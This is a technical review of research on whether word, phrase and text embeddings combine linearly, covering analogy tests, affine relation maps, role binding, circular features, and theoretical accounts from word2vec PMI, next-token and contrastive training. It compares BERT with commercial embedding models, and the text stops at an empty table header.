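In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested word analogies on the hidden states of Llama 2. They suspected that information in these states other than meaning, such as spelling and grammar, was interfering with the arithmetic. To isolate the meaning, they used attention heads that earlier work had identified as copying word meanings from one place in a text to another. An attention head writes to the residual stream through a fixed matrix, the product of its output and value matrices. They summed these matrices for 80 meaning-copying heads and multiplied each hidden state by the sum, L.

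For the analogy between Athens and Greece and Beijing and China, they computed

L(Athens) − L(Greece) + L(China)

and checked whether L(Beijing) was the nearest of all the words in the task. Accuracy was 80% after this transformation and 47% on the raw hidden states. For capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model itself did when given five examples and asked to continue the pattern. A similar matrix, built from heads that copy exact tokens, worked better for changes of spelling such as "code" to "coding".

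The offsets seem to exist in small parts of the hidden state, and the rest seems to obscure them. For most tasks, a matrix built from all the attention heads did worse than one built from only the selected heads. Feucht and colleagues could also reduce the selected-head matrices from 4,096 dimensions to 256 without losing accuracy.

Analogy tests have a well-known weakness, which is that they usually exclude the three question words from the possible answers. Suppose the vectors are

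| man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | (1.2, 5) | (5, 1) | (5, 3) |

Then king − man + woman = (5.2, 1), and the nearest word is "king". If the test excludes "king", the nearest remaining word is "queen", and the answer counts as correct. But the offset from man to woman is (0.2, 0) and the offset from king to queen is (0, 2). These offsets are at right angles, so the answer is correct only because "queen" is close to "king".

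Feucht and colleagues kept the question words among the candidate answers and found that wrong answers were often question words. Including those words makes their test stricter than the usual one, but limiting the candidates to words in the task, rather than the whole vocabulary, makes it easier.

Clusters are weaker evidence for vector offsets than analogies are. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) plotted the tokens for questions, separators and answers in six language models, and found that each type formed its own cluster in a small subspace. This shows that countries and capitals, for example, differ on average, but an offset that solves analogies must also take each country to its own capital.

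### Relations that no offset can represent

Some relations rule out a constant offset whatever the model has learned, but a linear map can still represent them.

| Relation | One constant offset | One linear or affine map |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | possible | possible |
| Word to its opposite | impossible | possible, as a reflection |
| Word to its first letter | impossible | possible, by discarding differences |
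| Day to the next day | impossible | possible, as a rotation |

For some relations, a single offset v can be exact only if different words have the same vector. If v takes "possible" to "impossible" and "impossible" back to "possible", then 2v = 0, so the two words have the same vector. Feucht and colleagues say they expected poor results for opposites for this reason. If v takes both "rain" and "remember" to their first letter, R, then those two words must also have the same vector. Days of the week form a cycle, so seven steps of v must return to the starting day, which means 7v = 0 and all seven days have the same vector.

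Failed analogies for such relations are evidence against an offset, not against linear structure in general. A fairer test allows any affine map.

### Approximating relations by affine maps

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, ran such a test on 47 relations, mainly with GPT-J, an autoregressive model with 6 billion parameters. In "Miles Davis plays the", they took the hidden state s at the end of "Davis" in a middle layer, and the final vector o from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many non-linear layers lie between the two. They approximated all of them by

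o ≈ βWs + b

Each entry of the matrix W measures how much one coordinate of o changes in the model when one coordinate of s changes slightly. They averaged W and the constant b over eight examples of the relation. W underestimated how much o changes from one subject to another, so they also multiplied it by a factor β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J in one experiment.

Hernandez and colleagues call the linear approximation faithful for a new subject if it predicts the same next token as the full model. In almost half of the relations, it was faithful for more than 60% of subjects. For company chief executives, none of the linear methods they tried exceeded 6%, even though GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. So the model had the information, but these methods could not reproduce how the model retrieved it from a single hidden state.

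A pure offset, s + b, was less faithful than the affine map for every type of relation. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for word forms, where a matrix with no constant did nearly as well as the full affine map. However, *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which adding one "get capital" vector to words such as "Poland" or "China" produced the right capital. These results are compatible if the model's later layers process the sum before an answer appears, because those layers can apply transformations that the offset alone does not.

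To test whether the model uses these linear relations, Hernandez and colleagues ran them backwards. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they took the final vector o′ of a guitarist and changed s by

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice they used an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions of W. The edits succeeded for most of the relations with faithful maps, and edit success correlated with faithfulness at 0.84 across relations. Like McCoy and colleagues' edits, these edits show that the linear structure influences the model's answers.

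### Why do some relations fit better than others?

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found an equally wide range in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The affine map matched the model's answer for 87.5% of capital cities but 7.5% of people's fathers. They then tried to predict this match rate, or faithfulness, from the subject alone. They placed subjects in the neutral prompt "{} is known for", averaged the model's slopes, and measured how highly the resulting map ranked the model's answer to each question. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness across 28 relations. They conclude that linearity depends largely on which facts a subject's vector already makes prominent.

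The number of possible answers also affects how well a map scores. The map for the gender of a name did better than its prominence would suggest, probably because there are only two possible answers. For universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could score well without identifying any particular university. Maps for fathers, mothers and chief executives, which have hundreds of possible answers, did worse than predicted. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for always giving the most common answer. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the layer and β using the same subjects they scored, so their figures are somewhat optimistic. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that good affine maps are more likely when a relation's subjects and objects often occur together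 in the training data.

An affine map can perform poorly even when the subject's vector contains the answer in linear form, because eight examples may give a poor estimate of W. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) instead trained affine probes on many examples, in five language models, and tested them on new subjects. On a set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, the probes for three of these models ranked the right token first in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. Hernandez and colleagues' maps approximate what the model does, but a trained probe can rely on information that the model does not use, so these results only show what the vectors contain.

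The same paper shows how a transformer can store facts linearly but retrieve them non-linearly. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to memorise random facts about 4,096 subjects. Each subject's learned embedding contained a sum of parts, one for each relation, and a small feed-forward network selected the part needed to answer the question. The researchers then froze this network and gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded new facts, many of which the network retrieved without further training. When the embeddings had too few dimensions, 78% to 84% of the errors were answers to a different question about the right subject.

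The selection is non-linear because it depends on the subject and the relation together. Once the relation is fixed, the same selection applies to every subject, so a linear map may be able to do it.

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test. From a sentence's vector, a probe has to match the probabilities that the model would give to each answer, not only identify the most likely one. For the tense of a sentence, the average divergence between the probe and the model was 0.02 for Llama 3.1 and 0.23 for the smaller Gemma 2. Truthfulness was also largely linear, while results for language and subjectivity were weaker or depended on the model. A model that gave every sentence the same probabilities would pass this test, so Valer and colleagues also measure how much a model's answers vary between sentences. The test does not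 require those answers to be right. Llama was poor at recognising subjective statements, but the probe could approximately recover its wrong answers from the middle layers.

### "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog"

A plain sum ignores word order, and adding a vector for each role does not help, because

dog + agent + man + patient

is the same sum whichever animal does the biting. The representation has to bind each word to its role, and this takes a multiplication.

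The tensor product ⊗, which McCoy and colleagues used, is one way to do it. Let dog = (2, 1) and man = (1, 3), with the roles agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, we get

| Sentence | Plain sum | Sum of tensor products |
|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | (3, 4) | (2, 1, 1, 3) |
| Man bites dog | (3, 4) | (1, 3, 2, 1) |

The first two coordinates now contain the agent and the last two the patient, so a linear map can read out either one. The result is still a sum of one vector for "dog as agent" and another for "man as patient". It is also linear in the word vectors, because the roles are fixed.

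With ten roles and 1,000 coordinates per word, this method would need 10,000 coordinates. Multiplying each word vector by a matrix specific to its role avoids this, because the result still has 1,000 coordinates. For example, if "dog" is (2, 1) and "man" is (1, 3), agents can stay as they are while patients turn by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). Then "dog bites man" is (2, 1) + (−3, 1) = (−1, 2) and "man bites dog" is (1, 3) + (−1, 2) = (0, 5). The sums differ, but two coordinates cannot store two arbitrary words exactly, so a decoder has to rely on knowing which words are possible.

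McCoy and colleagues used sums of this form to reproduce word order in several language models. Word order is therefore evidence against plain addition of word vectors, but not against linear structure.

### Which colour belongs to which object?

A sum of word vectors cannot distinguish "a red cube and a blue ball" from "a blue cube and a red ball", because both contain the same words. Adding the embeddings of whole objects also fails if those embeddings factorise, as in the original grid, where both pairs sum to (6, 5). The sum can record which colour goes with which shape only if the embeddings depart from factorisation. For example, if the blue cube moves to (9, 5), its sum with the red ball becomes (10, 6), while the other pair still sums to (6, 5).

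*When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) found that CLIP and similar models often failed to prefer the correct caption for an image to one with the attributes or relations swapped. If CLIP's embeddings were exact sums of word vectors, they would lose the information about which words go together, and no later step could restore it.

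Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found that CLIP's text embeddings and image embeddings both contain information about which attribute belongs to which object. CLIP fails to use this information when it compares the two embeddings by cosine similarity. Applying a learned linear transformation to the text embeddings before the comparison made CLIP much better at matching attributes to objects.

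Suppose, for example, that embeddings have three coordinates. The first records which words or objects are present. Of the other two, one records how words are paired in text, and the other records how objects are paired in images.

| | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue ball | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 1) |
| Blue cube, red ball | (3, −1, 0) | (3, 0, −1) |

Every text has a dot product of 9 with every image, and all the vectors have the same length, so cosine similarity cannot identify the right match. A linear map that moves the second text coordinate to the third position changes the first text to (3, 0, 1), which has a dot product of 10 with the right image and 8 with the wrong one.

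CLIP's errors are therefore evidence against judging composition by its raw cosine similarities. The success of the linear transformation shows that the embeddings are not just sums of word vectors, and that linear methods can recover at least some of the additional information.

### Features on circles and shells

The best-known counterexample to the strong hypothesis is the days of the week. Lee and colleagues cite Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), who found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the middle layers of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days, and also the months, in circles. On an ideal circle, day k would be at

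(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

No single direction can represent this arrangement. But Yao and colleagues point out that a circle lies in a two-dimensional subspace, so it is compatible with versions of the hypothesis that allow features to have more than one dimension.

The points for the days of the week have other linear properties. A rotation by about 51 degrees, which is a linear map, takes each day to the next. Each day is also linearly separable from the other six, because the points are the corners of a seven-sided polygon.

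Linearity does fail when the number of days to add is itself an input. To add an angle b to an angle a, the model needs

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

which multiplies coordinates of the day by coordinates of the step. For any fixed step this is a linear map of the day, but no linear map of the two inputs together can compute it.

Numbers can follow a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues cite work that found that GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3 represent the numbers in two-digit additions on spirals. On an ideal spiral, adding one rotates some coordinates and shifts another by a constant, so a single affine map can still take each number to the next.

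Concentric shells, where a feature's value determines a vector's length rather than its direction, are a more serious counterexample. If one shell surrounds another, no flat boundary can separate them, even after a linear transformation. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found such shells for token positions, but in GRUs, a type of recurrent network, rather than in transformers.

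## Why would architecture and training produce linear structure?

Several training objectives make inner products between vectors match logarithms of probabilities. Logarithms turn ratios into differences and products into sums, so if word probabilities factor in a simple way, the vectors should combine by addition. The argument is clearest for word2vec, where training sets each word's vector directly.

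### Word2vec fits log-probability ratios

Skip-gram word2vec learns one vector w for each word and a second vector c for each word in its role as a neighbour, or context. The usual version trains on real pairs of neighbouring words, with n random pairs added for each real one. The model computes the probability that a pair is real as σ(w · c), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Writing s for w · c, training maximises, for each pair,

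p(w, c) log σ(s) + n p(w)p(c) log σ(−s)

The derivative with respect to s is zero when eˢ = p(w, c) / (n p(w)p(c)), so the best score is

w · c = log [p(w, c) / p(w)p(c)] − log n

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Levy and Goldberg proved this result in 2014, and *Comprehend DeepWalk as Matrix Factorization* (2015) gives a similar short derivation.

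The derivation assumes that training can set each pair's score independently. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) points out that Levy and Goldberg's proof therefore needs at least as many dimensions as there are words. Real models have a few hundred, so they can only approximate the table of PMI values. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) writes this approximation as a weighted least-squares fit. The fit can be loose. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) compared trained word2vec vectors with those predicted from PMI and found a correlation of only about 0.55 for many words.

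### From ratios to analogies and phrases

PMI can also be written as log p(c | w) − log p(c). Subtracting one word vector from another cancels log p(c) and log n, which leaves

(king − queen) · c = log [p(c | king) / p(c | queen)]

Suppose that "man" and "woman" have the same ratio for every context word c. If "beard" is eight times as likely near "king" as near "queen", for example, it must also be eight times as likely near "man" as near "woman". Then

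(king − queen − man + woman) · c = 0

for every c. If the context vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector satisfies this, so king − man + woman = queen.

A similar argument gives a condition for adding words into phrases, provided that the phrase has its own vector, as "Volga River" did. Suppose that, near any given context word, the two words of the phrase occur independently of each other:

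p(u, v | c) = p(u | c) p(v | c)

Dividing by p(u, v) and taking logarithms gives

PMI(uv, c) = PMI(u, c) + PMI(v, c) + K

where K = log [p(u)p(v) / p(u, v)] is the same for every context. The phrase vector is then the sum of the word vectors, apart from a correction that changes every score by the same amount. The condition is plausible for "red ball" but fails for "hot dog", because "mustard" is much more common near the phrase than its separate associations with "hot" and "dog" would suggest.

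### Why would the ratios match?

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive matching ratios from a simple model of language. They describe each word by d attributes with two values, such as royal or not royal, and assume that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. The ratio p(i, j) / p(i)p(j) for words i and j is then a product with one factor per attribute, and its logarithm is a sum:

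PMI(i, j) = Σₖ [rₖ + sₖ(aₖ(i) + aₖ(j)) + tₖaₖ(i)aₖ(j)]

Here aₖ(i) is +1 or −1 depending on whether word i has attribute k, and rₖ, sₖ and tₖ are constants. Changing the gender of word i changes its PMI with word j by an amount that depends on the gender of j but not on whether i is royal. Analogies therefore hold exactly. With eight attributes, the 256 possible words need at most nine dimensions.

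If royalty changed the effect of gender, the sum would need another term for their combination. The four words would no longer form a parallelogram, as happened with the grid when the blue cube moved.

This argument depends on the logarithm. The raw ratios are products, so they contain terms for combinations of attributes, and in the model these terms spoil the analogies as the number of dimensions grows. Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia with 19,544 analogy questions. Vectors built from logarithms did better than those built from raw ratios, and their accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions grew.

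The model also explains the surprising earlier finding that analogies still work when researchers delete the co-occurrences of the paired words, such as "king" with "queen". Gender affects how a word co-occurs with thousands of others, so removing a few entries from the co-occurrence table hardly changes the direction for gender.

*A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015) explains linear structure by treating text as a random walk through a space of topics. Korchinski and colleagues object that accounts of this type assume a perfectly symmetric space, which would make all the main directions of the PMI table equally strong. In Wikipedia, however, their strengths vary widely.

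Language statistics can also produce the circles described in the previous section. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. Suppose, as a simpler example, that each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite season. Vectors whose inner products match these numbers are

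| Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |

These points lie on a circle. With more items and other patterns of association, the coordinates are sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. Years do not repeat, so they form an open curve. A linear probe can recover the date because a weighted sum of these waves can approximate a straight line.

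When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in 1,000-dimensional word vectors. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" supplied the missing information. They found similar shapes in text embedding models and large language models, but their proofs cover only word embeddings and do not explain how context changes a vector, for example when a sentence makes clear that "May" is a month.

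### From words to whole texts

Skip-gram's original objective, as *Exploring phrase-compositionality in skip-gram models* (2016) writes it, is a softmax over the vocabulary. Next-token prediction has the same form, with the text vector λ(x) in place of a word vector. If the model's probabilities are correct, then

λ(x) · γ(y) = log p(y | x) + C(x)

where C(x) is the same for every token y. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses this similarity to extend the matrix account to language models, with concepts emerging as principal components of the training statistics.

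In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) prove what parallel directions require in this setting. The differences γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) are parallel, in the part of the space that affects predictions, if and only if

log [p(queen | x) / p(king | x)] = β log [p(woman | x) / p(man | x)]

with the same β for every text x. This is a demanding condition. After "The most powerful piece in chess is the", the odds of "queen" over "king" should rise sharply, while the odds of "woman" over "man" have no reason to change.

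Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that directions can align even when the odds do not match. In their model, a text settles some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open. Each full combination of yes-or-no values corresponds to one token.

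The argument depends on texts that do settle a concept. If a text settles gender as female, the probability of "king" should be zero. A softmax never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the difference between the scores of "queen" and "king". Let v = γ(queen) − γ(king), and let λ_f and λ_m be the vectors of texts that settle gender as female and male. Jiang and colleagues simplify the loss for this pair to

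exp(−v · λ_f) + exp(v · λ_m)

The difference between "woman" and "man" has the same loss and the same two text vectors, so gradient descent turns both differences towards the same direction. Suppose λ_f = (1, 0) and λ_m = (−1, 0), and the two differences start at (0, 0.3) and (0, −0.2), pointing in opposite directions. Training changes only their first coordinates. When both first coordinates reach 3, the cosine similarity between the differences is 0.986, and further training brings it closer to 1.

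Jiang and colleagues prove this limit for the simplified loss, first with fixed text vectors and then with text and output vectors trained together from a suitable starting point. When both are trained, the difference between the text vectors also aligns with the difference between the output vectors. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97, even though the dependencies between concepts were random.

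They tested the predicted match between text and output vectors on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For passages in two languages, they averaged the change in the text vector from one language to the other, then compared this average with the 27 directions Park and colleagues had computed from word pairs. The change from French to Spanish aligned best with related language directions, though the cosines were much lower than in the simulations. This supports the prediction but cannot show that gradient descent caused the alignment, because they tested only a finished model.

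The proofs also leave out the network. They assume each text has its own freely adjustable vector, so nothing in them connects the vector for "red ball" with the vectors for "red" and "ball".

### Why alignment may stop short

Trained networks rarely reach a cosine of 1. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) derive the final alignment in a small linear network that receives objects with two colours and two shapes. They measure alignment by α, the cosine between the shape offset for red objects and the shape offset for blue ones. In the grid with the moved blue cube, these offsets are (1, 2) and (5, 3), so α is 0.84.

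Let ν be the strength of the part that depends on particular combinations of colour and shape, divided by the strength of the part that depends on shape alone. Under their symmetry assumptions,

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

and training ends at the value of α for which ν = √(ν_input × ν_target). If the inputs have a cosine of 0.6 and the targets 0.8, for example, the network's internal vectors end at about 0.71. They reach 1 if either the inputs or the targets have no part that depends on combinations.

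Yang and colleagues also found that depth increases alignment in linear networks, while common non-linear functions reduce it. In the image model DINOv3 and Google's language model Gemma 4, removing non-linear steps improved alignment and helped linear probes generalise. This is evidence that linear structure does not come from training alone, because the same data and objective can produce different alignment in different architectures.

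### Models with the same predictions

Marconato and colleagues ask which linear properties follow from a model's predictions, however the model learned them. Suppose two models with d-dimensional vectors give every token the same probability after every text. Comparing each token y with a reference token y₀ gives

λ(x) · (γ(y) − γ(y₀)) = λ̃(x) · (γ̃(y) − γ̃(y₀))

where the tildes mark the second model. If d of these differences are linearly independent in the first model, we can solve the equations to get λ(x) = Mλ̃(x) for one matrix M. When M is invertible, the two models have the same flat boundaries and the same factorisations.

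Marconato and colleagues extend this result to models with different numbers of dimensions and with too few independent differences. The linear map then relates only the parts of the vectors that affect predictions. For example, suppose we add a coordinate to every text vector, set to 1 for "blue cube" and 0 for the other three texts in the grid, and give every output vector a 0 there. The probabilities stay the same, but the four text vectors no longer form a parallelogram.

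This is why the theorem covers only some linear properties. One of these concerns questions added to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model has the property if an affine map can turn the text's vector into the part of the text-plus-question vector that determines the answer. If the map uses only the parts of the vectors that affect predictions, the theorem shows that models with the same probabilities either all have the property or all lack it, but it doesn't show which.

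Researchers often see parallel differences in plots of whole vectors, which the theorem does not guarantee. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the number of dimensions, the training algorithm or the architecture may keep the irrelevant parts of the vectors small. The theorem also requires two models to have identical probabilities and vocabularies, so it does not directly apply to real models that only perform similarly.

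### What contrastive training adds

In contrastive training, a model compares an item x with several candidates, one of which is its true partner. If the other candidates are random draws from the data, the probability that a candidate y is the true one is proportional to p(y | x) / p(y). With a softmax over the candidates, the best score is therefore

f(x) · g(y) = τ log [p(y | x) / p(y)] + C(x)

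where f and g are the encoders for the two sides and τ is a temperature that scales the scores. This is PMI again, but between whole texts, or between images and captions. Next-token scores differ because they also have to reflect how common each token is. A large component shared by all text vectors can help with this, by giving frequent tokens a higher score everywhere. Contrastive scores divide out frequency, so they do not need such a component.

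Contrastive training also tends to remove shared components because it pushes random items apart. Encoders usually scale their embeddings to length 1, so a component that raises every score equally takes up length without helping to identify the partner. Consider a single encoder used for both sides. When the scores are small compared with τ, the push depends mainly on two quantities, the average cosine between random items and the variance of those cosines. The average cosine is the squared length of the mean embedding. If the mean is zero, the variance is

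Σᵢ qᵢ²

where qᵢ is the share of the total variance along principal direction i. This sum is smallest when the shares are equal, so contrastive training flattens the spectrum, which is the list of these shares. With 768 equal shares the sum is 0.0013, but if one direction has 40% of the variance, it is at least 0.16.

A flat spectrum makes cosines easier to interpret, but it does not make embeddings compositional. Random vectors, for example, have an almost flat spectrum but no additive structure. For the embeddings of a phrase's parts to add up to the phrase's embedding, the texts paired with them in training must satisfy the independence condition from word2vec. If training pairs queries with documents, the documents that match "red ball" should be those that match "red" and "ball" separately, apart from a constant factor in the probabilities. This is plausible for many descriptive phrases,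 which may help explain why the commercial models in Nagar and colleagues' study did so well. Even then, if all embeddings have length 1, the sum can only approximate the phrase's embedding.

### Recovering hidden factors up to a linear map

Under stronger assumptions, training can recover the factors that generated the data, apart from an unknown linear map. For contrastive training, suppose each item has a hidden vector z of length 1, all directions are equally common, and p(y | x) is proportional to exp(κz(x) · z(y)) for some constant κ. The best scores then satisfy

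f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = τκ z(x) · (z(y) − z(y₀))

If there are enough independent differences on the left, then f(x) = Az(x) for some matrix A. This result depends mostly on the assumption about pairs, which is hard to check for text. Even when f recovers z up to a linear map, the embeddings are additive only if z itself is a sum of parts.

For next-token prediction, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that discrete hidden concepts generate both the text and the next token. They prove that

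λ(x) ≈ A[log p(c | x)] + b

where the bracket lists the log probability of every possible combination c of concepts. The result needs enough independent output vectors, and a text and next token that together almost determine the concepts. Other conditions limit how much the probabilities of the concepts can change from one token to another.

If the concepts are independent given the text, log p(c | x) is a sum with one term per concept, and so is λ(x). However, the terms represent the probabilities of concepts, not the meanings of words. The map A may also merge combinations of concepts, because twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations, while Llama 2's text vectors have 4,096 dimensions.

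Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on Llama 2 and the Pythia models. For each of 27 concepts, they computed a direction from pairs of words and trained a linear classifier on the same pairs. Each classifier aligned mainly with the direction for its own concept, as the theorem predicts. But a classifier trained on a few pairs in thousands of dimensions should align with the differences between those pairs anyway, so this is weak evidence for the theorem.

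### Why a sum over layers is not a sum over words

Residual connections give every transformer one kind of additive structure. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, write the final vector of a BERT token as

e = i + h + f + c

where i comes from the token's starting vector, h from attention, f from the feed-forward networks and c from constants and mean corrections. The equation is exact, apart from rounding. To measure the importance of a term t, they computed (e · t) / (e · e), which adds up to 1 over the four terms.

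The starting vector dominates in the first layers, but its share falls to 0.045 at the last layer. The feed-forward share is 0.4 or more in most layers, while attention never averages above 0.3. The constant term makes up to 23% of the final vector, and Mickus and colleagues suggest it contributes to anisotropy by pushing all embeddings towards the same region.

This sum exists whether or not the model represents phrases additively, because each term can depend on every word in the text. Suppose an early layer produces the original parallelogram of colours and objects. A later feed-forward network could then add

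(4, 1) × max(0, blue + cube − 1)

where "blue" and "cube" are 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise. The update is zero for three of the phrases and moves "blue cube" from (5, 4) to (9, 5). The final vector is still an exact sum over layers, but the embeddings no longer factorise.

BERT's feed-forward networks do appear to be nonlinear in practice. When Mickus and colleagues fitted a linear map from each network's inputs to its outputs, 30% to 60% of the variance remained unexplained. The feed-forward term was also the best single predictor of masked tokens. A linear classifier trained on it was right 53.8% of the time, compared with 49.3% for attention, 15.1% for the starting vector and 55.7% for all four terms together. Because of normalisation, even the other terms are not independent.

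Residual connections make it easy for a network to preserve additive structure from earlier layers, but later layers can still change it.

### What the theories predict for masked and next-token training

The formulas for the best possible scores show how closely the objectives are related.

| Training | Best inner product | Vectors it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | PMI − log n | one per word |
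| Next-token prediction | log p(next token given earlier text) + C | the text so far and each output token |
| Masked language modelling | log p(hidden token given both sides) + C | the hidden position and each output token |
| Contrastive training | τ × PMI + C | the pooled embeddings of both items |

Masked and next-token training have the same form, and the arguments above apply whether the text lies on one side of the predicted token or both. Jiang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used masking in their simulations, although they presented their results as explanations of next-token prediction. The theories therefore give no general reason to expect concept directions in Llama but not in BERT. Text on both sides should settle more concepts, and in Jiang and colleagues' account, settled concepts drive alignment.

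For phrases, autoregressive models and BERT differ in which vectors the objective trains. When an autoregressive model reads "red ball", it predicts the next token from the vector at "ball", so the formula applies to that vector. BERT's formula applies mainly to positions where training has hidden or replaced a token. Its training selects 15% of tokens for prediction and leaves a tenth of those unchanged, so only about 1.5% of all tokens are both visible and used as targets. At those positions, the correct answer is the token itself. BERT's [CLS] vector had a separate task, judging whether one passage followed another. The theories therefore predict very little about BERT's vector for a visible phrase.

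They do make a prediction for autoregressive models, but it is not that phrases should add. If λ(red ball) were equal to λ(red) + λ(ball), then

log p(y | red ball) = log p(y | red) + log p(y | ball) + C

for every next token y. "Carpet" is a likely word after "red", so the sum would raise its score after "red ball" too, where it makes little sense. At the last layer, the vector should therefore depend more on what can follow "ball" than a plain sum allows. Contrastive training avoids this problem because it does not require the embedding to predict the next word. If this reasoning is right, adding a contrastive stage should affect the additivity of phrases more than choosing between masked and next-token training.

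## Do bidirectional and autoregressive models differ in how well their embeddings add?

Nagar and colleagues think so. They suggest four reasons why sums of word embeddings worked worse for BERT than for the commercial models:

- BERT's embeddings depend on the words on both sides, so they may capture interactions that a sum cannot reproduce.
- Masked training rewards predicting words from context, which may not encourage additive structure.
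- BERT's tokeniser breaks compounds into fragments.
- BERT is smaller than the other models, and it learned from less text.

All four are plausible, but Nagar and colleagues did not vary any of them separately. The models they compared also differ in pooling and contrastive training, which may matter more.

### What two-sided context does to a sum

The argument about context has some force when a model averages its token vectors. Let h(ball | red) be the vector at "ball" when "red" comes before it, and ignore special tokens. The embedding of "red ball" is then

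causal mask: ½[h(red) + h(ball | red)]

no mask: ½[h(red | ball) + h(ball | red)]

In the phrase "red ball", a causal mask leaves "red" with the same vector it has when it appears alone, so only the vector at "ball" can change. In a bidirectional model both vectors can change, and a change in either can make the phrase's embedding differ from the sum of its words' embeddings.

This advantage disappears if the embedding is the last token's vector, h(ball | red). Information about "red" then reaches the embedding only through attention, as it does with BERT's [CLS] vector. Nagar and colleagues embedded each phrase without surrounding text, so [CLS] and the last token of an autoregressive model would both depend on the same two words.

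The argument about masked training has a similar weakness, because next-token prediction also rewards predicting words from context. As for the tokeniser, Nagar and colleagues give the example of "deepfake", which BERT might split into "deep" and "##fake". A split between the two words seems more likely to help additivity than to harm it, though a split within a word could harm it.

Adjective–noun phrases partly test the tokeniser explanation, since they have a space between the words and mostly use common words such as "red" and "ball". BERT separated these phrases from random pairs better than it did compounds, which fits the explanation, but still far less well than the commercial models did.

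### What kind of models were the others?

Nagar and colleagues describe their comparison as "bidirectional vs. encoder-decoder" in one place and as bidirectional vs. autoregressive in another. These contrasts differ because an encoder-decoder model processes its input with a bidirectional encoder and generates its output with an autoregressive decoder. If the commercial embeddings came from such a model's encoder, they would be bidirectional too.

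The paper identifies the commercial models by vendor and number of dimensions (768 for Google, 1,024 for Mistral and 3,072 for OpenAI). It does not give their attention masks, sizes, training objectives or pooling rules. Nagar and colleagues say only that the Mistral and OpenAI models "may be trained with objectives or architectures" that preserve composition better.

A model that began as autoregressive may now use bidirectional attention, so its origin isn't enough to tell which attention mask it uses. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways of giving bidirectional attention to decoders, as autoregressive transformers are usually called. It cites Google's Gemini Embedding as an example of an embedding model adapted from a decoder.

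Companies sell all the commercial models for search and for comparing texts, so their developers had reason to optimise the pooled vector itself. BERT's developers did not optimise [CLS] for similarity. Nagar and colleagues chose [CLS] because earlier research had found that it held the most semantic information, and they list not fine-tuning BERT as a limitation.

### Small contrastive models do well

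An appendix to their paper reports the plain sum's separation on adjective–noun phrases for additional models. The last column converts each score to a share of the maximum divergence, again assuming that the scores are square roots.

| Model | Separation | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.810 | 95% |
| OpenAI Large | 0.779 | 88% |
| OpenAI Small | 0.770 | 86% |
| FastText | 0.555 | 44% |
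| BERT | 0.542 | 42% |

Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because CLIP scores high and the text encoders in the standard CLIP models are about as small as BERT. CLIP's score does not show that bidirectional models can do well, since its text encoder uses a causal mask. The encoder was trained with a contrastive objective, not next-token prediction, so its high score could come from the mask or from the contrastive training.

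SBERT provides the missing combination of a bidirectional encoder and contrastive training. The version Guo and colleagues tested has only six layers and about 23 million parameters. Their test lets us compare four models on the same sentences, though it concerns factorisation rather than the addition of word embeddings. "Share of room" is again the normalised score.

| Model | Mask | Pooling | Gain in cosine | Share of room | Hits@5 |
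|---|---|---|---|---|---|
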